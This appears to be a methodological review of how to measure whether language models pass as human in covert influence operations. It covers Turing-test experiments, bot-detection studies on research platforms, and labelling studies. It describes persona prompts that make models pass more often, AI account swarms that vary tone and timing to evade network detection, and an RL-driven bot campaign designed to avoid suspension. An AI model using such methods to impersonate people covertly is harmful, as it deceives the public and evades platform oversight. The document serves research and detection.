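# Whether language models can pass as humans in covert influence operations: how to measure it

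## What it means to pass as human in a covert operation

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion through accounts or outlets that hide who runs them. Such operations predate AI that can write. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 53 covert campaigns in 24 countries between 2013 and 2018. Language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write more of it, now do part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users, very likely in Russia, who had ChatGPT write social media comments promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. Other operators have automated more of the work. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by ChinaTechNews,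 describes hundreds of AI agents (models that operate software on their own) opening networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filling them with false posts.

An AI-run account is a social media account whose posts a language model writes, whether or not a person checks them. "Social bot" is an older term for an automated account that presents itself as a person. The two categories only partly overlap. If someone pastes ChatGPT's text into a fake profile by hand, the account is AI-run but is not a social bot. Social bots also include accounts that use no language model, such as one with a stolen profile photograph whose script reposts the same slogan every hour.

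A claim that a model "passes as human" in a covert influence operation can be checked only if it specifies what passed, who took it for human, and how often the same people took real humans for machines. Published claims tend to be vague on these points. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study for the finding that AI-written election disinformation is indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of evaluated instances, and infers that the tools platforms built to flag synthetic content are increasingly inadequate. But the finding concerns only articles, and platforms' tools can also use an account's age, its posting times and its resemblance to other accounts.

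### What can pass, and before whom

A single post, a conversation, an account with a history, and a network of accounts can each pass as human, and one can pass while the others fail. In an invented example, an operator runs 30 accounts that oppose a planned tram line in a mid-sized city, and a language model writes everything they post. A single post passes when a commuter reads a complaint about lost parking outside a bakery and suspects nothing. The conversation fails when a resident who finds the post odd asks which bakery, and the fluent reply puts the shop on the wrong street. The account fails when a moderator opens the profile and finds 400 comments in three weeks, all about the tram. An investigator at the platform then exposes the network by finding that all 30 accounts were created within the same two days and shared the same four articles in the same order.

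A study that showed survey participants only the comments might have reported that this model passes nearly every time, even though the operation would have lost all its accounts within the month. Conversely, readers may think a machine wrote a stiffly worded comment, but a moderator who sees that the account has ten years of ordinary posts will leave it alone.

The real cases show the same gaps between levels. Some accounts in the Russian operation looked like everyday users, but OpenAI noticed that they mainly posted the institute's articles, a clue visible in an account's history but not in any single post. At the level of the network, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detection generally looks for accounts whose activity is so similar that they are unlikely to be independent. They expect future "swarms" of agents to keep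 persistent identities and vary their tone and timing, which would weaken that method. Experiments in which people rate posts one at a time cannot test this forecast, because it is about networks.

The audiences differ as much as the targets. Casual readers give a post a few seconds without asking who wrote it. Suspicious users do ask, and they can reply, look at the profile or search for the photograph. Moderators, whether volunteers or staff, see complaints and an account's past behaviour, but they may hesitate to act because a wrong ban harms a real person. Platform investigators have sign-up and login records and can compare thousands of accounts at once, mostly with software. Each of these is a judge, the person or program that decides whether a target is human or AI, and a result for one judge does not carry over to another. La Gatta and colleagues therefore scored their participants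 and the detection programs separately on the same experimental platform. A questionnaire that asks casual readers "did a human or an AI write this?" makes them suspicious, so it no longer measures how they judge posts in casual reading.

An operation can also fool everyone on the platform and still be detected elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, reported nine cases of groups that set up hundreds of accounts resembling those of ordinary people. According to WDBO, the company said it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work, so even an operation that fooled everybody would not by itself show what one model can do.

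An account run by a human can also misrepresent who is behind it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes two operations that OpenAI shut down in October 2026. The Iranian one used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. The Russian one ran a fake Latin American think-tank with the help of people who did not know who they were working for. Those people would correctly pass any test of whether they were human, even though they were serving a covert operation. A test of whether accounts seem human therefore measures only one part of the deception.

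### Passing and persuading

An account can pass as human without changing anyone's mind. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a well-known Twitter operation in 2016, relied on human operators, so its accounts had no machine authorship to hide. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which one percent of users saw 70% of its content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the operation may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but leaves open the question of whether AI-assisted campaigns do better.

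A text may also persuade people who know that a machine wrote it. If it usually does, an operator gains less from passing as human. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes, from 0 to 100, then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the messages, according to the 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author.

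Support moved by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Compared with the human label, the AI label changed the shift by −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant. Disbelief in the labels does not explain this, because 92.0% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

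This rules out a large penalty for being known as a machine, but not a modest one. The interval for the second comparison reaches almost three points, close to a third of the average effect, and the gap grew to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10) when the researchers excluded participants who had not believed their label. The setting also favored the machine, because the messages were factual, few people hold firm views on the topics, and both labels described the source as an expert. A covert account more often poses as an ordinary person with something at stake. On Reddit's r/changemyview, for example, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found first-person identity claims in 43% of the comments by covert AI accounts.

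In a newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults had a live conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the label also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions. The similar results with and without the basic label are little evidence about passing as human, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The smaller shift after fuller disclosure is more relevant to covert operations, because it suggests that operators most need to hide their purpose. Similarly, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut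 its success in correcting beliefs by 28%.

Other studies find that a supposed human author helps. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 on average under a human label and 2.48 under an AI label. The control group's average was 2.35, so the human label seems to have raised ratings more than the AI label lowered them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports an experiment with 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when participants thought their partner was human. Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images lowered belief in their implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because the soundness of an argument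 doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a picture is no longer evidence that something happened once people know it was fabricated.

Passing as human probably adds little to the persuasiveness of a factual argument, and more to that of personal testimony or a weak argument. It also matters in two ways that a labelling experiment with a single message can't measure. First, the major platforms ban fake accounts, so an account that a moderator recognises as fake can no longer persuade anyone. Second, 30 accounts that pass look like 30 independent residents, which may sway people even if no single comment does.

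### Counting the verdicts

Whatever the level and the audience, scoring begins with a two-by-two table that compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. This requires knowing for certain which targets are AI and which are human (the ground truth), and choosing which of the two is the signal the judge is trying to detect. Here the signal is AI, like disease in a medical test, so calling an AI account "AI" is a hit. Some studies treat "human" as the signal instead, which swaps the names of the rates, so a reader comparing two papers should first check which convention each uses.

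In an invented example, a moderator judges 100 AI-run accounts and 100 accounts of real people.

| Truth | Verdict "AI" | Verdict "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run account | 60 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Human account | 20 (false alarms) | 80 (correct rejections) | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of AI accounts that the moderator calls AI, which in this example is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human accounts that the moderator calls AI, here 20%. The pass rate is the share of AI accounts that the moderator calls human. It always equals 100% minus the hit rate, so here it is 40%. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the moderator labels correctly, here 60 AI accounts and 80 human accounts out of 200, or 70%.

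An AI pass rate means little unless it is compared with the share of real people judged human. Here that share is 80%, so the AI accounts, at 40%, pass half as often as people do. If the moderator had called only 40 of the 100 real people human, the AI accounts' pass rate would still be 40%, but it would match the human rate. Accuracy would drop to 50%, and this moderator could not tell the two groups apart.

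The pass rate also depends on which answers readers can choose. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Counting the unsure readers gives a pass rate of 39%, while excluding them gives 56%, which could be reported as AI text fooling more than half of those who make a guess. The experiment included no human-written messages, so it can't show how often these readers would have thought a human wrote a real policy expert's message.

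The unit counted has to match the claim as well. A judge who reads ten posts from each of 200 accounts has seen 2,000 posts but only 200 accounts, and results counted by post can differ considerably from results counted by account.

Response bias is a judge's tendency to favor one answer. A moderator who calls every account human gives the AI accounts a 100% pass rate, even if they can't tell AI accounts from human ones. Researchers therefore measure skill (d′) and bias (c) separately. The base rate is the true share of AI targets among all those the judge sees, which the table sets at 50% for the sake of example. On a platform where AI-run accounts are rare, the moderator in the table, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would be wrong in far more than 20 of every 80 "AI" verdicts.

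## Tests in which judges know a machine may be present

Hit and false-alarm rates depend heavily on what the judges see and what the researchers tell them beforehand. In most experiments, the researchers announce that some of the texts, profiles or chat partners come from a machine, and the announcement alone can change the result. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes a chat experiment in which Kober and colleagues warned some participants that their partner might be a chatbot. The warned participants judged their partner correctly 85% of the time, and the others 52% of the time. The direction of this gap is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain because only 21 women took part. Announced tests probably overstate how often casual readers notice a machine. Casual readers will usually miss AI text that warned judges miss, and may also miss text that warned judges catch.

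Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged texts, images or voices. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for university language teachers judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. Most results were near 50%, and only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above it. This count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many items each had read. In a study by Goodman and colleagues, two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with a sample size of two, even that does not count as better than guessing. Ramos did not average the results because the studies had too little in common, and no single figure from the review applies to social media accounts.

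Results vary partly because the tests use different formats. Researchers use five main formats, ranging from a single text without context to a live chat with two partners.

### One text judged alone

In the simplest format, a participant reads a comment, an article or a profile and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used this format for news. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments, on a sliding scale from human to machine, of articles written by people or by one of six language models. The ratings of human and machine articles did not differ significantly, even for models small enough to run on a good home computer. Participants also rated on a second scale whether the article was legitimate or fake, which is useful because a reader who distrusts an article's content might otherwise express that by calling it machine-written.

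A non-significant difference does not prove that readers have no ability, so a study that claims they have none should report how large an ability its sample could have missed. Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments in a row, though their average participant made only two, so the finding rests on the few who made that many. Even so, a study that has each judge read 100 comments should check whether the last 50 verdicts are less accurate than the first 50.

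Tests of this kind have been run for longer on personal texts. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind posted on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written the text 50 to 52% of the time. They did no better when they were paid for correct answers (51.6%) or told after each answer whether they had been right (51.2%).

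The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, so they must have relied on some of the same clues, many of which were wrong. They tended to attribute texts with grammatical mistakes to AI, although people had written most of those texts. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although the AI texts mentioned family about as often. But AI texts were more often repetitive or nonsensical, and a simple rule that used only other readers' reports of these two faults identified the source 58.8% of the time. Near-chance accuracy can therefore mean either that the texts contain no usable evidence or that the judges use both good and bad clues, which cancel out.

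Showing judges single texts gives the researcher almost complete control. The human and AI samples can match in topic and length, and thousands of people can each read a few items at little cost. But judges cannot open a profile, read a thread or ask a question. In the invented campaign against the tram line, this format would test whether the commuter suspects the complaint about parking outside the bakery. It suits claims about single posts and quick comparisons between models, provided the pool includes real human texts on the same subject.

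### Two texts side by side

Researchers can rule out a habit of answering "human" by using a forced choice, in which judges see one human and one AI item together and say which is which. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) used this design with whole Reddit discussions in *The Collective Turing Test*. They took real threads from December 2023 and had a language model replace every comment. They kept the usernames, profile pictures and order of replies, and gave the model each original comment's word count as a target. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side and knew that exactly one was human.

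After attention checks, 203 judges and 1,205 judgments remained. The judges picked the human thread 61% of the time overall, 56% when Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had written the other thread and 66% when GPT-4o had. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the 39% error rate exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing a Turing test. That bar is lenient, because guessing between two threads produces a 50% error rate. The judges erred less often than guessing would, so they could tell the threads apart, though not well.

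The researchers had expected judges to do better with longer threads, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. They found no reliable trend across threads of one to 16 comments. Judges did better with eight comments than with one, but were close to guessing with 16, perhaps because their attention flagged. The researchers also gave the models only a short instruction to behave like Reddit users and no individual characters to play, a handicap that an operator would not accept. Of the 58 most accurate judges, most explained their choices by style, such as a tone too formal or polite for Reddit.

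Side-by-side comparison is good at revealing small differences between models, but its scores need converting before they can be compared with scores for single texts. It is also unrealistic, because no one on a real platform receives two threads with a guarantee that one is human. The judges could read how the supposed users treated one another, but could not join the thread to see how those users responded to them.

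### A static feed of profiles

In *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?*, Rossi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) tested profiles rather than texts alone. In May 2022, they showed 375 Americans an imitation Twitter feed. Each person saw four profiles from a pool of nine real and nine artificial ones. Each profile had a picture, a name, a handle and one post about the war in Ukraine. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the artificial posts by summarising news articles, and an image generator made the faces.

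Participants labelled 18.2% of the artificial profiles and 20.3% of the real ones as bots, and their overall accuracy was 48.9%. In a newer experiment, included in the review by Ramos, Saucier and colleagues had 565 students and other American adults judge whether social media accounts were bots. These judges also performed at about chance.

Nine artificial profiles are a small sample of what such a system can produce. The share of viewers who recognised a profile as artificial ranged from 10% to 27% across the nine, and 41.5% of those who saw one real profile took it for a bot. More judges would have made these percentages more precise, but would not have shown how often people would recognise other profiles from the same system. A feed study that aims to describe a model therefore needs many profiles as well as many judges.

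To keep judges from relying on incidental details, Rossi and colleagues used only accounts of white men with common English names and removed likes, reposts and posting times. This makes the comparison cleaner, but some of the removed details are what give fake accounts away in practice. The judges also could not open a profile to read its earlier posts. The researchers expect that full profiles would make suspicious accounts much easier to spot, but argue that few users check them. A static feed can therefore support claims about what people believe while scrolling, but not a claim that an account would go undetected by a moderator who reads its last 400 comments.

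### A live conversation with one partner

When judges can ask questions, the machine has to respond to whatever they bring up. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each participant chat by text for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. Despite the paper's title, they judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4, so the 54% does not mean that GPT-4 seemed as human as a real person.

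*Human or Not?*, an online game by Jannai and colleagues, was far larger, attracting over 1.5 million users in its first month. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. After two minutes, players judged their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. The bots therefore passed in about 40% of their chats, and players recognised real people more than 68% of the time. Players chose to take part, and the bots' characters were part of the entertainment, so the figures apply more to a guessing game between strangers than to a political argument.

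Di Maio and colleagues tested people and machines together in group chats, which are closer to a comment thread. Their 17 human participants chatted for three minutes in groups of four, without knowing how many of the others were AI, and then marked who was human. They reached 72% accuracy against agents that ran on fairly small open models. With 17 participants, 13 of them from computing, this figure is only a rough indication. The agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, a clue that the Reddit experiment removed by controlling word counts. Tests that match texts by length can therefore underestimate how easily people would detect live accounts.

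A chat with one partner resembles a user privately messaging an account or arguing with it in a thread. Researchers can control how long the chat lasts, how fast messages arrive and what share of partners are machines. The main weakness is that judges can compare their partner only with their own idea of how a person would answer. A judge who accepts a wide range of answers as human will pass nearly every partner, human or machine. The format suits claims about conversations, as long as some judges are randomly assigned to talk to real people under the same rules.

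### A human and a machine at once

In the most demanding format, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. Jones and Bergen reported two such experiments with modern models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a third, with longer conversations, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

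The first two experiments involved 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. Judges saw both chats on a split screen and wrote the first message in each. They knew that one partner was a machine, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* also explains. After at most five minutes, they had to say which one was human.

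The machine was ELIZA or one of three language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, or Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. The basic written instructions, or prompt, said that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also gave the model a character to play. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so guessing would give 50%. These are the win rates over 1,023 games.

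| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were not choosing at random. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games, and a 50% win rate for a language model would have meant nothing. Judges rejected ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were paying at least some attention. Some who thought ELIZA was the human explained that an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o is a more convincing check because it is modern and fluent, while ELIZA is easy to identify. The same judges identified GPT-4o in almost four out of five games when it had only the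 basic prompt.

Of the two persona models, Llama won 56% of its games, which is compatible with guessing but doesn't show that judges were guessing. Among undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%. At the lower end, judges would have been identifying the human in almost two games out of three. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and was far above chance in both groups, so its judges were noticing a difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who reversed every choice would have been right in 73% of those games. For an operator, being mistaken for human matters more than being indistinguishable from one. For someone who trains moderators, the difference matters because a consistent error is easier to correct than pure guessing.

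Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each partner with their ideas of how people and machines write, and a program can match their idea of a person better than a particular student who answers tersely. The judges' questions fit this account. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few judges who wrote something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate. These tactics may work, or people who think of them may be better judges anyway.

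Judges had very little evidence in the five-minute games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge decided after about four replies from each partner. In the third experiment, 205 Prolific participants played 396 15-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. We cannot attribute GPT-5's lower win rate than GPT-4.5's to the extra time, because the model also changed. Llama allows a fairer comparison because the model, prompt and recruitment site stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in 15, but samples of this size could produce such a drop by chance, so the extra ten minutes may have helped judges a little or not at all.

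Jones and Bergen cite earlier tests of older language models, using the same three-party format, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Judges identified GPT-4.5 with a persona in only 27% of games. These findings are compatible because several parts of a test's design can change the result. The effect of the prompt is the best documented. Adding the persona alone lowered identification of GPT-4.5 from 64% to 27%. With the basic prompt, judges identified the older GPT-4o in 79% of games, so using an older model without a persona raises detection most of the way from 27% to 90%.

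Differences in time and instructions could explain some of the remaining variation in judges' accuracy. More time lets a judge follow up on an odd answer, although the 15-minute experiment suggests that the benefit is small, at least for paid volunteers. Jones and Bergen gave their judges no feedback between rounds and suggest that rewards or practice might make people more accurate. Their human partners only had to be themselves, whereas in some passages Turing has both the man and the machine pretend to be a woman. Making the human partners pretend too would probably make the judge's task harder, so following Turing more strictly on this point would not explain why earlier judges did so well. Reports that "AI passes the Turing test" can therefore be compared only if they specify the model, the prompt, the time limit and the judges.

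Judges in the three-party test can compare the machine with a real person, and they know exactly how many machines to expect. Social media users have neither advantage, so a high win rate is impressive. But the human partners were strangers with nothing in common to talk about except, in one group, their university. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Residents of a city with a tram dispute have far more shared knowledge to draw on, such as which street the bakery is on. The test can support the claim that a model can pass as human in a short chat with a suspicious stranger, but it doesn't show whether the model could keep up a local identity for months. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more as a better guide to long-running deception.

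### Which AI samples the judges see

The pass rate depends on how researchers choose which AI texts to show the judges. Suppose half of a model's comments fool every judge and half fool none. A random sample would give a pass rate of about 50%. If the researchers first discard the comments that sound odd to them, the same model's pass rate may approach 100%.

Jakesch and colleagues measured how much selecting AI texts can change the result. In three further experiments, they trained programs on earlier participants' verdicts to choose the AI self-descriptions most likely to seem human. Judges called 65.7% of these human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI texts and 51.7% of texts by real people. Depending on which AI texts it reported, a paper could therefore truthfully conclude that AI seems more human than humans or that the two are tied. Editing AI text has a similar effect, since *A moral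 Turing test* found that reworked AI answers were harder to detect.

Researchers can also select among models and prompts. Jones and Bergen tried seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study, then used the best performers in the main experiments. They tested these again with new participants, so the 73% is not just a lucky result from the exploratory study. It is still the result for a well-chosen set-up, and the 36% with the basic prompt is a better guide to what happens when someone makes less effort. Live tests do have an advantage over collections of texts, because the judge sees whatever the model writes and the researchers cannot pick its best answers within a conversation.

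Whether a study should test typical or selected output depends on the use it is meant to represent. A person who writes one important article with a model's help can generate 20 drafts and keep the best, so a test of selected texts is fair. An automated account that replies to hundreds of people a day posts nearly everything it produces, and a moderator who reads its history will also see its worst posts. A pass rate for hand-picked comments would overstate how well such an account passes as human. Either way, a study should state how many texts the model produced, how many the judges saw, and who or what chose them. Rossi and colleagues, for example, generated their profiles by script with as little human adjustment as possible, to imitate mass production, and checked the posts by hand only for violent or otherwise objectionable content.

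### Who supplies the human comparison

The human texts need as much care, because if they are strange, judges will mistake real people for machines and the model will seem to do well. Bouleimen and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, in which participants identified discussions written by GPT-3 59% of the time. The human discussions came from crowdworkers paid to add comments to Reddit posts. Someone who invents a comment for money may not write like a person who cares about the subject. Bouleimen and colleagues instead used comments that real Reddit users had posted for their own reasons.

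Most of the real profiles in the Copenhagen feed belonged to journalists, politicians, celebrities and pundits with verified accounts, because the researchers could be sure that these were real people. They removed the most famous ones, but a lesser-known journalist's post about Ukraine still reads like professional writing. The artificial posts were summaries of news articles, so participants may have been unable to separate the two because both sounded like the news. The experiment does not show whether the artificial profiles would have been harder or easier to detect next to ordinary users, such as someone who complains about petrol prices with two spelling mistakes.

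The 73% result compares a carefully instructed model with uninstructed volunteers. The people in Jones and Bergen's experiments also tried to convince the judge that they were human, but they had no persona to play and no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same persona instructions. The comparison is reasonable for covert operations, where the other users in a thread have had no coaching either, but it is a poor basis for claims about the limits of what people can do.

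A newer danger is that the "human" texts may not be human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot at hand. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would scan their text. Most writers in both groups pasted in the chatbot's output. On a scale where 1 means a straight copy, the median text scored 0.98 without the notice and 0.95 with it. Judges then read one text from each group and chose the one that "was written by a human." They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time.

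Most pairs contained no human text, and the judges did not know this, although the study's title suggests a test of whether people can detect AI. Tabach recruited the 251 volunteer judges through Reddit advertisements, LinkedIn, Instagram and about 300 personal WhatsApp contacts. They all used the same link, so the number from each source is unknown. Since the writers also came from Tabach's own circles, some judges may have known them. People finished only 76 of the 315 sessions they started. The 1,999 choices covered just 41 texts, so the small preference for warned writers could depend on a few of them. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the preference for warned writers falls to 52%.

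The pasted texts matter more than the 54% for the design of other studies. Researchers who pay people to write "human" comments at home may receive a lot of chatbot output, and judges who correctly call it AI will be marked wrong. This lowers the measured accuracy and makes the model seem to pass. To avoid the problem, researchers can watch people write, record their keystrokes, or use posts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Reddit threads are from December 2023, which is too late to rule out chatbot text. However, the topics and slang in older posts reveal their age, so a judge who notices can separate them from new AI text without knowing how machines write.

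## Tests in which accounts are planted without warning

People reading a comment thread normally assume that other people wrote it, and they attribute a slightly odd sentence to a tired or pompous writer. Once researchers have warned them about machines, the same sentence may be enough to make them conclude that an AI wrote it.

A warning can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In an invented example, 1,000 people read an AI-written comment about a tram line and another 1,000 read a resident's comment. A warning raises the share who suspect the AI comment from 3% to 55%, and the share who suspect the resident's comment from 2% to 45%. Reporting only the 55% would overstate how often people suspect the AI comment in ordinary reading by a factor of about 18.

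To measure ordinary suspicion, researchers have to plant accounts among people who are not looking for them, then find out what those people thought. The best-known such experiments each do only part of this. Researchers on closed platforms asked participants which accounts were bots, but the participants knew to look for them, while those who planted accounts on Reddit without warning never asked users what they thought of the accounts.

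### The Notre Dame experiments

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) used a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They wrote ten personas and ran each on three language models (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2), making 30 bot accounts. Over three rounds of four days each, the bots discussed world politics with 36 human participants. After each round, the participants had to say which accounts were bots. They were right 42% of the time.

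The choice of persona affected the verdicts much more than the choice of model. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* reports that two of the least detected personas were women who posted political opinions and whom the researchers had described as organised and capable of strategic thinking. The models are now several generations old, so the 42% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the design is still instructive, partly because of what it leaves out.

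The participants knew that both bots and humans were present, though not in what proportion. They had longer to form a view than judges in a five-minute chat, but they still knew it was a test. The researchers also gave each human participant a persona to play, written in the same way as the bots' instructions. A student pretending to be a retired officer with firm views on NATO may sound as artificial as a model given the same persona, so the experiment doesn't show how the bots would have done among people who were being themselves.

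A coin toss's 50% is the wrong comparison for the 42% figure when the two kinds of target are not equally common. This is easier to see in a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), which showed threads from the first experiment to 1,095 people recruited online. Each participant saw the opening post and first five replies of two threads, and marked the replies they thought a bot had written. They could not reply or look anything up. Their accuracy was again 42%.

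Participants got 58% of their answers wrong, and in 49% of all answers they mistook a bot's post for a human's. (Radivojevic and colleagues call the 49% a false negative rate, but it fits their other results only as a share of all answers.) At least 49% of the posts participants judged must therefore have come from bots, so someone who answered "bot" every time would have done better than the participants, who were right 42% of the time. Bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 posts (85%) in the full collection from the first experiment. People who usually answer "human" will score badly on such a mix even if they have some ability to tell bots from humans. The match between the two studies also means less than it appears to, since Radivojevic and colleagues note that the errors were distributed differently in each.

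In the follow-up, participants marked the bots in a thread, then rated how comfortable they had felt while reading the posts they attributed to bots and to humans. They reported feeling less comfortable with the supposed bots. Radivojevic and colleagues interpret this as an "uncanny valley" effect, or unease about something almost human. But someone who has just labelled a post as a bot's may report discomfort because of the label. If participants had rated their comfort before anyone mentioned bots, the ratings could have shown whether AI posts cause unease in readers who have no reason to suspect them.

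### Five days among 80 bots

*Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations* (Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on DartPost, a research platform that imitates a commercial social network. The researchers recruited 225 Americans and ran four covert campaigns among them. Each campaign used 20 bots to promote a favourable view of one topic: the US government's response to COVID-19, a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million, an optional public health insurance plan, or the safety of genetically modified food. In total, 80 of the 305 accounts were bots, and the rest belonged to the participants. La Gatta and colleagues then analysed how well the participants had recognised the bots.

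A reinforcement learning program ran the campaigns, learning by trial and error which actions earned it a reward. At each step, it chose whether a bot should post, follow someone, like something or do nothing. It was rewarded when bots attracted human followers and shifted opinions, and penalized when an automatic detector suspended a bot. Each campaign started with five active bots and 15 in reserve to replace those it lost.

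La Gatta and colleagues describe how the program chose when to post and how favourable each post should be, but they don't say what wrote the text, so it may not have been a language model. They used language models as detectors. The experiment therefore concerns social bots that adapt their behaviour, and it is weak evidence about whether AI-written text passes as human.

The participants were supposed to use the platform for at least 30 minutes a day for five days. At the end of each day, they reported in a survey which accounts they suspected of being bots. Accurate reports earned a bonus, and nobody told them whether their reports were right. Only 86 of the 225 recruits were active on the platform, 32 of them every day.

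By the second day at the latest, everyone knew the question was coming. The first day is the closest to ordinary use, provided the sign-up instructions had not already explained the bonus. Participants made only five reports that day, all of them wrong. They did better from the second day onward but did not keep improving. Bots may have left more evidence by the second day, or the first survey may have made people more alert. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking a different group each day, so that nobody faced the question twice.

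#### Comparing the scores

La Gatta and colleagues report most of their results as F1 scores. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and recall is another name for the hit rate. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which equals twice the number of correctly flagged bots, divided by the number of flagged accounts plus the number of bots. The score runs from 0 to 1. It gives no credit for recognising a human account as human.

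An F1 score should be compared with a baseline, because a detector with no skill can score well above zero. Flagging all 305 accounts catches all 80 bots, so recall is 1 and precision is 80/305, or 0.262. The F1 score is then 2 × 80 / (305 + 80), or about 0.42. If an account counts as flagged when anyone reported it, the participants found 42 of the 80 bots and had a higher F1 score of 0.549.

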